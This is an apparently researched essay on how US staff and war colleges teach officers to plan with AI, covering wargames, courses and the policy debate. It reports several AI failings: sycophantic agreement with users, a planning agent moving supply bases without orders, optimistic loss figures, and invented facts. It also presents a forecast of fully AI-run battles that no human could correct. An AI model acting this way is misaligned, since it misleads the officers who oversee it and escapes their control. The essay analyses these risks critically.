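# Whether professional military education should cultivate AI fluency or skepticism

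## What officers learn at staff and war colleges, and what AI planners do

Professional military education (PME) is the schooling officers receive between assignments throughout their careers. It differs from training, such as a gunnery course, which prepares people for particular equipment or tasks. In PME, an officer might spend a year studying and planning campaigns. PME schools have begun to teach officers to plan with artificial intelligence, but their faculties disagree about what kind of officer this should produce. Some want graduates who use AI in everything they do, while others want graduates who can reason without it, or who have tested it often enough to know when to overrule it.

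### The ladder of officer schooling

The Joint Staff's *Officer Professional Military Education Policy* (2024) divides American officers' schooling into five levels tied to rank. Future officers learn the basics of the services before they are commissioned. Lieutenants and captains learn a specialty and its tactics. Majors attend intermediate schools, lieutenant colonels and colonels attend senior ones, and generals and admirals take courses in executive leadership.

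Staff colleges are the intermediate schools and war colleges are the senior ones. *Breadth or Depth* (Wadle and Venable, 2025) puts the typical staff college student at about 13 years of service and the typical war college student at about 20. Staff colleges teach the operational level of war, meaning the conduct of campaigns, and prepare majors to plan operations in a headquarters. At the Army's Command and General Staff College, whose resident course lasts ten months, the planning process is the main subject and history supplies the context. War colleges teach strategy and high command, and their students study whether and how military force can serve a political aim. Not all staff college students go on to a war college.

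Staff and war colleges both list critical thinking among their aims. The Marine Corps Command and Staff College exists in part to develop "critical thinkers", the Air War College to educate "critical and strategic thinkers", and the Joint Staff expects officers at every level of joint education to be able to tell reliable information from unreliable. Officers need these skills because planners work from incomplete and sometimes contradictory reports about an enemy who is trying to deceive them, and commanders see mostly what their staff chooses to show them. Mistakes also become harder to undo at higher levels. Wadle and Venable quote the historians MacGregor Knox and Williamson Murray, who argued that armies can correct errors in operations and tactics but that strategic mistakes "live forever".

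The Joint Staff also wants schools to assess students under conditions close to those of the job. Those conditions include both a headquarters with a working AI system and one whose network the enemy has jammed.

### How a staff plans, and where the machine comes in

Military staffs plan in a fixed sequence. American joint headquarters use the Joint Planning Process. Army headquarters use the military decision-making process, which Harrell (2026), in *Staff Processes in LSCO Part III*, describes as the main planning method of a division staff. The steps are much the same in both. The staff works to understand the mission, develops several candidate plans, called courses of action, then wargames and compares them and recommends one to the commander, who decides. An Army handbook, *Military Decisionmaking Process*, has a chapter for each step, from receipt of the mission to the commander's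 approval, and then covers the written order.

In a hypothetical case, a division receives an order to secure a port within ten days so that relief ships can unload there. Its staff has an AI planner, a system that drafts, compares or wargames courses of action and is today usually built on a large language model.

The staff starts with mission analysis. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the step where the staff states the problem before anyone proposes a solution: which tasks the order spells out or implies, what limits apply, what the staff knows, what it has to assume, and what the commander still needs to find out. In the example, the AI planner reads the order, its annexes and several hundred pages of intelligence, and returns a draft within minutes. The draft includes the port, the deadline and a ban on shelling the old town. It omits the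 implied task of holding the bridge, which relief trucks must cross to leave the port. The bridge appears in one annex and the truck route in another.

Next the staff develops courses of action. The AI planner drafts three, which a major edits: an advance along the coast road, a landing from the sea and an approach through the hills. The staff then wargames each option, a step doctrine calls course-of-action analysis. They play it through move by move, with someone acting for the enemy. The AI planner can take the enemy's part or run the option through a simulation many times. Human staffs often rush or skip this step. Harrell reports that Army observers at division exercises see plans pass from development to targeting without a wargame. They also see staffs try to develop and wargame a course of action in one meeting, although a wargame needs a finished course of action. The AI planner's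 speed at this step is a large part of its appeal. In the example, though, the simulated enemy never attacks the bridge, because the bridge was given no importance in the mission analysis.

The staff compares the options by speed, expected losses and fuel. The AI planner fills in the table and ranks the coast road first. The staff recommends it, the commander agrees, and the AI planner writes up the order. An officer could have noticed the bridge at any stage, but each document looked complete. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues note more generally that whatever a staff misses in mission analysis carries through the rest of the plan.

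Most of this is plausible. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (Park, Shim and Kim, 2026) proposes a South Korean design that would use AI techniques at each stage of planning, including a language model to interpret the higher headquarters' plan. *The Machine Staff* (Richards and Arrington, 2026) describes an AI system assigned to build courses of action at Nellis Air Force Base in 2025. *Operational Art In The Digital Age* (Hochfellner, 2026) accepts that AI can support and even emulate parts of operational planning, and for that reason warns against relying on it uncritically. It is hard for outsiders to judge how mature the military systems are because, as Park and colleagues point out, secrecy keeps most technical details from the public.

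### Why a wrong plan can look right

A language model is a neural network that its developers have trained on enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next, and then trained further to follow instructions and solve problems. An AI planner gives the model the order, the intelligence, the relevant doctrine and a request. The model generates its answer piece by piece, with each piece depending on everything before it. Current models often work through a problem in writing before they answer, and a planner may also let them consult maps, query a database of units or run a simulation. Without these tools, or if the model doesn't use them, nothing ensures that the plan matches the fuel actually in the depots. A model can reproduce the headings, vocabulary and confident tone of manuals and published orders whether or not the plan's content fits the situation. A rushed staff tends to produce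 a document that looks rushed, which gives the reader some warning, but a language model's worst plan can be as cleanly written as its best and include a fluent explanation. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) counts such explanations among the things that make machine advice seem more credible.

Military planning also rarely has a single correct solution, which *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) identifies as a difficulty in testing these systems. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues, most of whom work at the company Scale AI, addressed it by asking experts what a sound mission analysis would have to contain. They gave twenty models ten invented crises, each in a packet of ten to twelve documents, and graded the resulting briefs against 1,257 requirements. The best model met 62 percent of them. In the main comparison, models included 58 percent of the required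 points when a single document stated the answer, but only 33 percent when they had to infer it. About six in ten failures were omissions. One packet named seven partner governments, but a model's brief referred only to "willing regional partners", which reads well but is too vague to plan from. The researchers had no briefs by human staffs to compare, so the scores show how far the models fell short of an expert checklist, but not whether a tired division staff would do better.

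Asking a language model to check its own work may not help. Language models are prone to sycophancy, a tendency to agree with users even when the users are wrong. If an officer asks whether a plan is sound, the model may say yes even if it isn't.

Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, describe a wargame at the Army War College in July 2025 in which a team of officers asked Donovan, a Scale AI planner then running on GPT-4o, for a solution. The plan looked valid but took no account of limited resources. Half an hour into play, the team realized it would not work, but one member defended it anyway, saying, "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal, and GPT-4o is now several generations old. A better model would make this mistake less often, but people might still respond the same way to the mistakes that remain.

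### Fluency, skepticism and reliance

The officer who defended Donovan's plan showed deference, which means adopting a machine's recommendation in place of one's own judgment. Deference is often reasonable; most drivers defer to a navigation system in a strange city. Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated advice without enough checking, or to miss a problem because the machine did not flag it. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, distinguish errors of commission, in which people act on bad advice, from errors of omission, in which they fail to act because no alert came. Defending Donovan's plan was an error of commission, and overlooking the bridge in the invented division was an error of omission. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives two reasons why people follow bad advice: they overlook signs of an error, or they take the system's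 judgment to be better than their own.

General skepticism is a lower willingness to accept any machine advice, right or wrong. It guards against bad advice but also leads people to reject good advice, which can do serious harm. Kahn and colleagues cite the cruiser USS Vincennes, which shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

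Every faculty presumably wants discriminating reliance, which means accepting machine advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) takes from human-factors research the principle that trust should match a tool's actual reliability. But an officer who correctly trusts an AI planner to be right nine times in ten still has to work out which recommendations are wrong.

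AI fluency is skill in getting useful work from AI systems, including instructing them, supplying them with data and checking what they return. Skepticism is an attitude, so more of one need not mean less of the other, though debate often assumes it does. An officer can have both, like a major who builds her own planning tools and distrusts every figure they produce, or neither, like a colonel who has hardly used a chatbot and forwards its first answer to the commander.

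Some evidence suggests that enthusiasm and caution, at least, can go together. Kahn and colleagues surveyed 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 university-educated people of similar age from nine countries. The cadets knew more about AI. They were also more likely to see many beneficial uses for it (agreement exceeded disagreement by 88 percentage points, against 73 in the public sample) and to worry about its dangers (36 points against 16). The public sample answered in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, so some of the difference may reflect three years of news about AI.

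### What the dispute turns on

Fluency includes the ability to check AI's work, and the debate is largely over how officers acquire that ability. Those who favor AI in everything expect officers to learn it through daily use. Those who put fundamentals first reply that officers cannot judge a plan they could not have written themselves. They favor AI-free checkpoints, which are assessments, such as oral or handwritten exams, that students take without AI. A third group wants students to test AI deliberately until they learn where it fails.

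These positions depend on four questions of fact, one of which is whether using AI weakens thinking. Cognitive offloading, or handing mental work to a tool, does no harm when the work is drudgery. It can otherwise lead to deskilling, the loss of a skill through reliance on a machine, or never-skilling, the failure to acquire the skill at all. Staff college students risk both, because a major with 13 years of service could lose judgment built through practice and may still be a beginner at planning campaigns.

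The central question is whether learning about AI makes officers defer to it less. All three camps assume that their kind of teaching will improve an officer's later decisions, but none can take that for granted. Lessons about machine error might make officers better at telling good advice from bad, or might make them suspicious of both. Long practice with a helpful tool might make them more trusting.

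The right balance between trust and skepticism depends partly on how good the AI planners are. Overruling a planner needlessly leads to deaths if its recommendations are usually better than the staff's, and so does deferring to it if its errors are common and hard to see. The balance will also shift during an officer's career, since a major who graduates in 2027 may still be serving in 2040, with AI planners that current courses can't describe.

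Finally, officers may not keep the habits they learned at school once they work in a headquarters, where they face deadlines, superiors with their own ways of working, and whatever software the command has bought. The Joint Staff intends to judge joint education by how graduates perform in operational assignments, but that will be difficult. Historians still disagree about whether the schools of the 1920s and 1930s helped the United States win the Second World War, and Wadle and Venable conclude from this disagreement that the effect of military education on performance is not easy to measure.

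## What the colleges now teach about AI

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, some institutions tried to keep it out while others experimented with it, according to Kelly Ihme and Matt Rasmussen, who teach at the Army War College. In *Embracing the Inevitable* (Small Wars Journal, 2025), they place their own college among the experimenters but don't name the institutions that resisted, so the article doesn't show how common bans were at military schools. By 2025 the two instructors were using half a dozen commercial tools to outline lessons, write quizzes and soften the tone of their feedback on student papers. They also had students check AI-written answers for errors and bias. The etiquette for crediting AI was still unsettled. A note above their article credits Google's Gemini with the abstract, while a note below it says the writing was solely the authors'.

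At Fort Leavenworth in Kansas, home of the Command and General Staff College, the Army's Combined Arms Center changed its policy to let students use AI tools. Its commanding general, Beagle, defended the change in *Faster Wars, Smarter Minds* (2025). He rejects the worry that AI will make soldiers lazy and writes that the Army must prepare leaders who know when to trust machines and when to question them. As evidence that teaching helps, he cites a pilot program in which noncommissioned officers scored 62 percent on a test of data skills before training and 92 percent after it. He calls this a 30 percent increase, but it is an increase of 30 percentage points, or about 48 percent. The soldiers evidently learned the material, but Beagle mentions no comparison group, and a test of data skills doesn't measure whether they became better at judging a machine's advice.

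### What Washington has asked for

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended turning the "senior military colleges" into centers of AI research and teaching. These are six institutions, including Texas A&M and the Virginia Military Institute, that prepare cadets for a first commission. The recommendation did not cover the war colleges, which have a similar name, "senior service colleges".

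The Pentagon's own strategy followed on January 9, 2026, in a memo signed by Secretary Pete Hegseth. In it, the Department of War (2026), as the Defense Department now calls itself, set out to become an "AI-first" force. The memo never mentions schools, but several of its provisions could affect them. One of its seven flagship projects is GenAI.mil, a platform meant to give all three million of the department's military and civilian personnel, including every officer at a staff college, access to leading commercial models. Each part of the department had 60 days to submit a plan for hiring and developing AI talent, which might include schooling. The memo also orders a review of funding for exercises that make no meaningful use of AI, but it doesn't specify whether a classroom wargame counts as an exercise.

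Hegseth wants the newest models in use within 30 days of their public release. A student in a ten-month course could therefore encounter several, and a lesson about one model's mistakes may be out of date before graduation. He also wants the department to fund AI projects mainly according to how much people use the systems and how the systems affect missions. Usage is a poor guide to how well people rely on AI, because an officer who forwards a machine's plan unread counts as much as one who spends an hour testing it. According to the memo, "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment."

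The memo's language has reached the colleges even though the memo gave them no order. In June 2026 two students at the Naval War College wrote an AI tool for wargames, and an official quoted by the U.S. Naval War College (2026) praised the work as part of "rewarding AI-first re-conceptions of the legacy approaches", a phrase taken almost word for word from the memo.

Hegseth's first orders to the schools themselves concerned other matters. On February 6, the Department of War's *Rebuilding the Warrior Ethos in Professional Military Education* (2026) ended officers' graduate programs at Harvard from the 2026–27 school year, on the ground that elite universities teach officers what to think instead of how. It does not mention AI. Three weeks later, the Department of War's *Aligning Senior Service College Opportunities with American Values* (2026) called for leaders "trained to think critically",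 and *Statement by Chief Pentagon Spokesman Sean Parnell* (Parnell, 2026) announced the end of selected fellowships. In March another memo, the Department of War's *Strengthening the Effectiveness of Our Senior Service Colleges* (2026), ordered a review of the war colleges' curricula and asked for "critical and reflective thinkers". A task force had 90 days to carry out the review. The public announcement, the Department of War's *Task Force to Ensure Senior Service Colleges Focus on Building Warfighters*, covers standards, faculty, curriculum and political bias, and also does not mention AI.

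The new directive came on November 9, 2026. It followed the task force's review, according to Newsroom America's *Hegseth Orders Sweeping Overhaul of Military Education to Refocus on Combat Lethality* (2026), which relays the department's press release. It applies to staff colleges as well as war colleges. Fletcher (2026), in *Hegseth to cut civilians from military service colleges, wants focus on 'victory'*, counts 33 separate orders. Parry (2026), in *Pete Hegseth Orders Military Education Overhaul as Impeachment Looms*, reports that from 2027–28 the schools will expand their teaching of AI, along with joint warfare, military history and national defense strategy. She does not say how many hours AI will get or what officers should be able to do with it afterwards.

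The orders on testing may matter more. Schools have 180 days, until early May 2027, to develop standardized wargames or comprehensive exams for the end of each course. *Hegseth's War on Thinking* (Resistance Kitty, 2026), an anonymous newsletter hostile to Hegseth, cites a transcript of his speech as saying that technology-assisted wargames will replace the long thesis as the main test of a war college student, alongside tougher oral examinations. The newsletter is a weak source, so this detail is worth checking against the full directive when it becomes available. A student can use a language model to do much of a thesis but very little of an oral examination. A technology-assisted wargame could test either the student's own planning or the student's skill at getting a machine to plan, depending on rules that the schools have yet to write.

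Some critics think the overhaul misjudges what American officers lack. Mackubin Owens, who taught at the Naval War College for nearly three decades, argues in the Washington Examiner's *Hegseth and the future of professional military education* (2026) that officers already plan and fight campaigns well but fail to connect them to political aims. The AI courses at Fort Leavenworth have so far concentrated on planning and staff work. If Owens is right, faster campaign planning would improve something the schools already do well.

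### Three days at the School of Advanced Military Studies

Instructors and students created most of these courses themselves. The first was a short module at the School of Advanced Military Studies, a Fort Leavenworth school that prepares selected officers to plan campaigns. In *Lethality, innovation, and transformation though AI education* (2025), Yandura, who teaches there, describes the module's three lessons, which took place in late July 2025 and totaled ten and a half hours of class time. They covered topics from the theory and ethics of AI to using the tools and leading units that have them. Students spent several hours with CamoGPT and Ask Sage, two AI systems available to military users.

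Six students from the previous class designed the module with two faculty mentors, and the faculty adopted their draft almost unchanged. This helped because students knew the gaps in their peers' knowledge, but it also meant that officers who had only recently learned the subject decided what the next class should learn.

Yandura reports that doubters changed their minds. Major Stuart Allgood said his thinking had changed by the end of the first day, and that after the second he could use tools he had never heard of before. The school's leaders planned to add more AI, starting with a practical exercise in operational warfare. But the article reports only opinions, and the module apparently didn't test whether students who became keener on AI also got better at spotting its mistakes.

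### The wargame of November 12, 2025

The best-documented use of AI in an American staff college is a wargame at the Command and General Staff College. Two instructors, Timothy Williams and Anthony Joyce, and four students describe it in *AI-Enabled Wargaming at the U.S. Army Command and General Staff College*, published in Small Wars Journal. Two staff groups of 16 officers took part, including some from allied and partner countries. They played the staff of a joint task force in the Indo-Pacific that had to break through a major power's missile defenses and reopen sea routes while the enemy attacked its supplies and networks. The groups spent three days developing courses of action, then wargamed them in one day.

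The organizers had built an agent, meaning a language model with its own instructions and reference material, on Vantage, an Army data platform. They gave it the scenario, joint doctrine, handbooks on the enemy and tables of the odds that a missile would destroy its target. Because language models reason poorly about maps, the organizers laid a lettered and numbered grid over the theater so that officers could give each unit's position as text. A spreadsheet with a fixed format recorded what each unit was to do, where and why. Faculty trained the week before, and students had two hours of instruction on writing prompts and overruling the agent.

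In each turn, the staff sections entered their moves in the spreadsheet, and one officer submitted them to the agent with a short prompt. The agent returned 800 to 1,200 words: a narrative of the fighting, tables of losses, new positions, fuel and supply levels, fresh intelligence and a list of things the commander would need to know. The officers then met for 60 to 90 seconds to question and correct the result before the next turn. Each turn took 15 to 25 minutes.

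The organizers report that the two groups completed nine full turns in under three hours, plus part of another about a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack on a supply hub. Other groups, working by hand at the same time, completed one or two. *US Army Command and General Staff College leads AI integration* (Hauck, 2026), an Army news story, compares the nine turns with an average of about two in a full exercise day with dice. The organizers don't make clear whether each group played nine turns or the two groups played nine between them, which would halve the advantage per group. Even so, the gain in speed looks real, and it comes at the step that staffs most often rush.

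The organizers also say that nine turns with AI amounted to 900 by hand, because the agent worked through many random versions of each turn. This method is called Monte Carlo simulation, in which a program repeats a calculation with new random numbers to see how much the results vary. The article doesn't explain whether the agent ran such a program or simply wrote out plausible figures. The comparison is wrong either way. Repeating a turn a hundred times shows how much luck matters under one set of assumptions, but the staff still make only one decision. If the agent underestimates the enemy's missiles, it will do so in every repetition.

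The claim most likely to be repeated is that the AI-enabled groups identified 40 percent more risks and branches (contingency plans for a change in the situation). The article doesn't say who counted them, what the totals were, how the counters decided that two groups had found the same risk, or how the college chose the groups. Some of the students who built the agent were in the groups and later helped write the article. Even if the figure is accurate, it is less impressive than it sounds, because a group that played five times as many turns and found 1.4 times as many risks found about a quarter as many per turn. That may only mean the first turns expose the obvious problems. But it leaves open whether AI helped the officers see more or just gave them more chances to look, and a longer list may include risks that don't matter. Senior observers judged the finished plans comparable to those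 of an experienced headquarters, although the article doesn't say whether they knew which plans had come from the AI groups.

The most useful part of the account describes mistakes by both the students and the agent. In the sixth turn, the agent detected a coming fuel shortage at a staging base, which the students responsible for supply had missed. The students had to correct the agent repeatedly. It underestimated how many missiles the enemy could fire at once, so they raised the enemy's lethality. Its loss estimates were optimistic, so they checked them against the missile tables. They also had to stop it from moving supply bases without orders. The errors about missiles and losses would have made an American plan look safer than it was.

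The organizers take the corrections as proof that human oversight worked, and say that officers exercised judgment more often than they would have by hand. The corrections show that students with two hours' instruction could catch some errors, but nobody counted the ones they missed. At an ordinary reading speed of about 240 words a minute, one person needs three to five minutes to read what the agent produced each turn, so a meeting of 60 to 90 seconds could only have covered points that someone had already picked out. Some errors were also easy to find because officers could check the agent's figures against the missile tables. That kind of check isn't possible when the error is an implied task missing from the plan.

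The Army's news story, by Hauck, contains a small error that illustrates what officers need to know. It says the agent "included 128,000 different data points", which suggests a large store of facts. The organizers wrote that the agent had a context window of 128,000 tokens. Tokens are the pieces of text, usually words or parts of words, that a language model processes, and the context window is the most it can take in at one time. In English, 128,000 tokens is somewhat under 100,000 words. When the agent reached this limit during the game, the officers had to repeat earlier information to it. A planner who believes the agent holds 128,000 facts has no reason to suspect that it has lost the order it received that morning.

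Hauck's interviews suggest that the students who built the agent formed a reasonable view of it. Regina Ebell, who had used AI only casually before, said she learned not to accept the first answer and called the agent "a partner you need to guide". Tyree Meadows, who wrote most of the prompts, warned against handing one's thinking to it. But they had spent far longer with the agent than most of the 32, and had watched it fail while they were building it.

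Williams, Joyce and their students urged the college to make AI the default method in every planning exercise from the 2026–27 academic year. They wanted every major to learn to build an agent, give it the right instructions and context, and quickly check and overrule its output. The college may not have gone that far. A July 2026 Army article about the college's plans for that year mentions more AI teaching but no rule about wargames. Hegseth's directive requires standardized wargames or exams but does not require AI to run them.

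### The elective

*New Army Command and General Staff College course creates AI sharpshooters* (Hauck, July 2026) describes AI Basics, a 48-hour elective that Williams and Joyce taught in the spring of 2026. Its 130 students included chaplains, medical officers and military police as well as the expected signal and intelligence officers. Nearly two thirds had little or no experience using AI in operations.

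Williams opened by asking how many people knew how their rifle worked. Soldiers learn to strip a rifle and clear a jam before they rely on it. He likewise wanted officers to know how developers build and train language models, what tokens are, and how a model takes in data. In the second part of the course, students built agents for their next units. Lieutenant Colonel Victor Simukonda of the Zambian army made one to help soldiers understand doctrine. Major Andrew Fletcher, a civil affairs officer, made one to analyze and share the information that small detachments collect, and took it with him to his new battalion.

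The rifle comparison is a good argument for teaching how the tool works, but a soldier notices a jammed rifle at once, while a language model's mistakes are seldom so obvious. Knowing about context windows would help an officer guess why a constraint is missing from a plan, but she first has to know the operation well enough to notice the omission.

Major Fletcher said the course had changed how he saw information, and that he now viewed data in terms of how AI could use it. This is a practical skill for an officer who has to supply data to a headquarters system. It could also lead officers to focus on information that fits in the system, such as fuel levels and unit positions, and give less attention to a rumor or a commander's hesitation on the radio. The article does not indicate that the course addressed this risk.

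Joyce hopes that graduates will teach their subordinates, who will later arrive at the college knowing more than the students before them. Augier and Porchia, in *AI in Military Education*, likewise expect schools to influence both what individual officers can do with AI and how the armed forces adopt it in the long run. Joyce also expects the number of graduates with AI skills to nearly triple in the following year. The college planned to move some of the elective's early lessons into the common core, which every student takes. If it did, the majors now at the college have studied AI in their first classes. The Air Force may introduce AI education more gradually. Stassis (2026), in *Air Force should regard AI as readiness issue across critical career fields*, reports that the RAND Corporation, a research organization, proposed short certificates in AI and other technologies, which people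 would accumulate over time and which would modernize existing schooling.

### Wargames at the war colleges

At the Army War College, AI has mostly helped the instructors. In September 2025, Thomas Spahr, Layton Mandle and Mike Stinchfield described the college's Pacific Strategy game in War Room, the college's online journal. Over three days, student teams play out a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. The first day covers six months of crisis, the second two months of war and the third 72 hours of fighting. Each turn ends with a half-hour briefing, a written plan of five to ten pages and a map.

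Earlier versions of the college's wargame had strict rules, and students spent their time learning the game instead of planning. The faculty turned to free Kriegsspiel, a nineteenth-century Prussian alternative in which an experienced umpire decides what happens without charts or dice. The Prussians complained that too few people knew how to umpire, and the college has the same problem because it wants a game that works for 400 students in 24 seminars. A language model now does part of the umpire's job. It compares the teams' plans, finds where they collide and recommends an outcome, then writes a timeline and an intelligence report. In large battles, the faculty decided who won and the model worked out the losses.

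In the first trial, the faculty gave the model no criteria for recommending outcomes, to see what it would do. Its recommendations took into account the balance between risk and decisiveness, how well each plan combined land, sea, air and other forces, and how the plan handled allies. The instructors were pleased that this roughly matched their curriculum. The match is weaker evidence of good judgment than it seems, because they had loaded the model with their own course material and told it to prioritize that material.

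The model sometimes invented facts, so instructors edited every report before students saw it. The seminars first used a government version of Ask Sage, a tool from the School of Advanced Military Studies' module, but it kept freezing and losing information. They then moved to ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, often on instructors' own paid subscriptions. This worried the organizers because even unclassified games could reveal how American officers think. The organizers call the results "universally positive", but they designed the game and report no measure of learning.

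This arrangement gave students plenty of practice at planning but very little at checking AI output. They used a language model to help write their plans but did most of the work by hand. Instructors removed the mistakes from AI-written reports before students read them, so the instructors got the practice in checking. The officers who played with Donovan at the college in July 2025, by contrast, received its plan directly.

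The Naval War College held AI lectures and workshops for incoming students on July 30, 2026, and for faculty the next day. Its president, Rear Admiral Darryl Walker, said AI can provide "crystal clear battlespace awareness" (U.S. Naval War College, 2026), a surprising promise to make to students who will plan against enemies trying to deceive them. On September 29 and 30 the college hosted its first conference on AI in analytical wargaming, the use of games to help commanders and researchers study a problem (U.S. Naval War College, 2026). Teaching games have a different purpose, and students who let a machine do most of the work, as an analyst might gladly do, may miss the lesson.

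These games are hard to compare with one another. A report on the Army War College's first symposium on educational wargaming, held in August 2026, found that instructors across the services had largely designed and evaluated their games in isolation, with few chances to agree on standards (Small Wars Journal, 2026). Scale AI's *Agentic Warfare* describes early experiments at the Army War College and elsewhere as "small and disconnected" and calls for a rapid expansion across the force. Scale AI makes Donovan and would profit from that expansion, but its description fits what the colleges have published.

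### Officers from other armed forces

Foreign officers have taken part in all three Fort Leavenworth courses, so American teaching about AI also reaches other armed forces. Major Callum Knight, a British intelligence officer, said the module persuaded him that AI would affect everything he did from then on. In the November wargame, one international officer distrusted the agent's probabilities and preferred dice, but by the fourth turn his group was using the agent's output to coordinate fires from several countries. The organizers shared files on Google Drive so that multinational participants could open them. Simukonda saw the elective as a way for partners to close the gap with the United States. These accounts don't describe what British or Zambian officers learn about AI at home.

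Americans in this debate often cite China as a reason to hurry. Williams, Joyce and their students write that competitors including the People's Liberation Army already use AI at scale to plan campaigns, and that delay would give them the initiative. They offer no evidence for the statement. It is also about Chinese headquarters, and is a poor guide to what Chinese staff colleges teach. An army could plan with AI in the field and still make its majors learn to plan by hand, perhaps for the same reasons that some American faculty give. Even if the claim is correct, it supports giving American headquarters better tools more directly than any particular way of teaching officers.

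### Where the hours go

Most of the time in these courses goes to operating AI. This is clearest in the elective, where much of the 48 hours went to building agents and most of the rest to how models work. Knowing this should also help with checking AI output, since an officer who understands why a model loses track of things has a better idea where to look for errors. At the School of Advanced Military Studies, hands-on work with the tools took several of the ten and a half hours, and theory, ethics and leadership took the rest.

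Checking AI output gets much less time. In the November wargame, it was covered in part of a two-hour class and in short meetings after each turn, which totaled 9 to 14 minutes over nine turns. Students surely did some checking outside those meetings, but nobody recorded how much. The clearest example of class time set aside for finding AI's faults is an exercise in which Ihme and Rasmussen's students criticize AI-written answers, but the two instructors don't say how long it lasts. None of the published accounts describes an instructor planting errors in a plan to see which students find them, although that would be easy to do and would show whether the teaching works.

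Officers still do a good deal of work without AI, mainly because the tools aren't yet part of every exercise. The other staff groups in November planned by hand, and the students in Pacific Strategy mostly did too. These exercises weren't designed as AI-free checkpoints, and there will be fewer of them as more instructors adopt the Fort Leavenworth methods. The examinations that Hegseth has ordered could become such checkpoints if the schools ban AI during them.

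## The case for using AI in everything

James Lacey, who teaches at the Marine Corps War College, wants AI in every part of an officer's schooling. He first argued for this in April 2025 in *Peering into the Future of Artificial Intelligence in the Military Classroom* (Lacey, 2025), and went further that November in *Transitioning Professional Military Education to All AI* (Small Wars Journal, 2025). In *A Guide to Collaborating With AI in the Military Classroom*, Woessner (2025) calls Lacey perhaps the most prominent advocate of embracing AI, but proposes a "middle way" instead.

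### Lacey's reasons

Lacey begins with how much students already use AI. In April he cited a statistic that 88 percent of college students use it several times a week. After asking dozens of military students, he guessed that well over half of them used it in some basic way. Schools had responded with a mix of bans and permissions, and some students had heard that they could lose credit for using AI. Lacey considers the bans futile because professors can't monitor or control what students do.

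He also thinks the bans protect skills that officers already have. He writes that every war college student is "rapidly approaching or already past the age of 40", can read and write, and knows that AI makes things up. A colleague told him of spending up to 20 hours a week teaching writing, which Lacey would leave to the writing center. This argument is stronger for reading and writing than for planning campaigns, at which many majors are still beginners.

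Lacey also thinks schools have a duty to make officers familiar with AI, because the services are putting it into their headquarters and he expects it to do most of the writing in his students' later careers. At school, AI can take over much of the summarizing and formatting, which would leave more time for discussion, wargames, case studies and staff rides (visits to a battlefield to study the decisions commanders made there). He would replace most lectures with these activities, since he believes students forget nearly all of a lecture within an hour.

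Lacey argues that AI usually strengthens critical thinking, contrary to the objection that it will weaken it. He defines critical thinking as questioning assumptions, which he says requires a large store of knowledge to test them against. Officers build that store through intense reading, study and wargames, all of which he expects AI to speed up. He therefore agrees with his critics that knowledge has to come first, but they disagree about whether an officer who studies with AI ends up with more of it or less.

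### How his view hardened

In April, Lacey doubted that AI could yet replace civilian professors at military colleges, although he thought it would soon make the bottom half of all professors superfluous. He compared AI to very bright research assistants whose work one always has to check. The professor would become a coach, opening class with a 10- to 15-minute talk and then mostly letting students argue with one another.

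By November he thought AI threatened the jobs of all but a few of those professors. He wanted AI systems to teach the basics of every course for two hours a day, several days a week, and to hold students back until they passed a test on each module. Lessons would end at ten in the morning, leaving the rest of the day for history, planning exercises, wargames and research. Schools could teach more students with fewer teachers. He said he wasn't writing to persuade skeptics, whose opinions were "no longer relevant", and predicted that limiting students' use of AI would soon amount to professional malpractice. Parry reports that Hegseth's directive of November 2026 calls for new human teachers, requiring schools to create "Warfighter Chairs" for colonels and lieutenant colonels who have recently held command.

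Lacey's main example of AI teaching in practice is the Alpha School in Austin, Texas, where children spend two hours a day learning from AI and the rest on projects. He reports that its test scores are in the top 0.1 percent nationally and calls the results astonishing even after controlling for its pupils' wealthy homes, but he gives no figures that isolate the effect of the teaching. He also cites a Harvard experiment with AI tutors. The Alpha School example is hard to reconcile with his answer to Woessner, whose worries he dismissed as suitable for high school students because military education "is not grade school". If officers differ enough from children to avoid those risks, they may not get the same benefits either.

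His latest article gives a different reason for studying war. In *Humanity's Last Order* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), Lacey predicts that AI will run the decisive opening battles of wars after 2030, and that any military that keeps people involved in the decisions will lose. Officers would write the commander's intent beforehand, a statement of aims and limits perhaps tens of thousands of pages long. He says this will require AI literacy and a deeper understanding of war than any earlier staff had. On his account, nobody could correct the order once the fighting began. AI would help draft it, but officers would have to find any missing implied task, like the bridge in the invented division's plan, before then.

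### What happened in his classes

During the 2024–25 academic year, Lacey let students use AI without limits in the classes he controlled, partly because the models were improving too fast for him to plan around them. One group turned its research into an essay, a 20-slide presentation and speaking notes in under half an hour. Another wrote a 6,000-word paper on the Philadelphia campaign of 1777 almost entirely with AI. Before an oral exam, one student had AI study Lacey's published writing, predict his questions and draft short answers, and the predictions included all four questions Lacey asked.

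For the following year, he planned to abolish writing assessments. Students would still write, using AI heavily, but would hand in their prompts so that he could follow their thinking. He would split seminars of 15 or 16 students into groups of seven or eight, modeled on Oxford tutorials, and expected to see easily in these smaller groups who had mastered the material. Students would prepare from a folder on each topic containing whole books, AI-written study guides, AI-generated podcasts, and a chatbot loaded with selected readings.

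A list of prompts is limited evidence of thinking because it shows what a student asked, but not whether she understood the answer or noticed its errors. She can also ask a second chatbot to write clever prompts for her. The tutorial is a much better test, provided the professor keeps asking follow-up questions. The student who predicted the exam could have memorized four good answers, but would have found it harder to prepare for Lacey's follow-ups.

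In the autumn of 2025, Lacey gave his students two classes, about four hours in all, on ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and NotebookLM, a Google tool for studying documents. He later asked them how they were using AI. Almost all had it summarize their readings or turn them into audio. Some had it argue against their own conclusions after class. Several had built agents. One student trained an agent on the methods of great commanders and used it to critique his answers to case studies. Another linked agents that followed the news and proposed changes to American strategy documents, and had other agents comment on the changes as President Trump, Hegseth and Secretary of State Marco Rubio.

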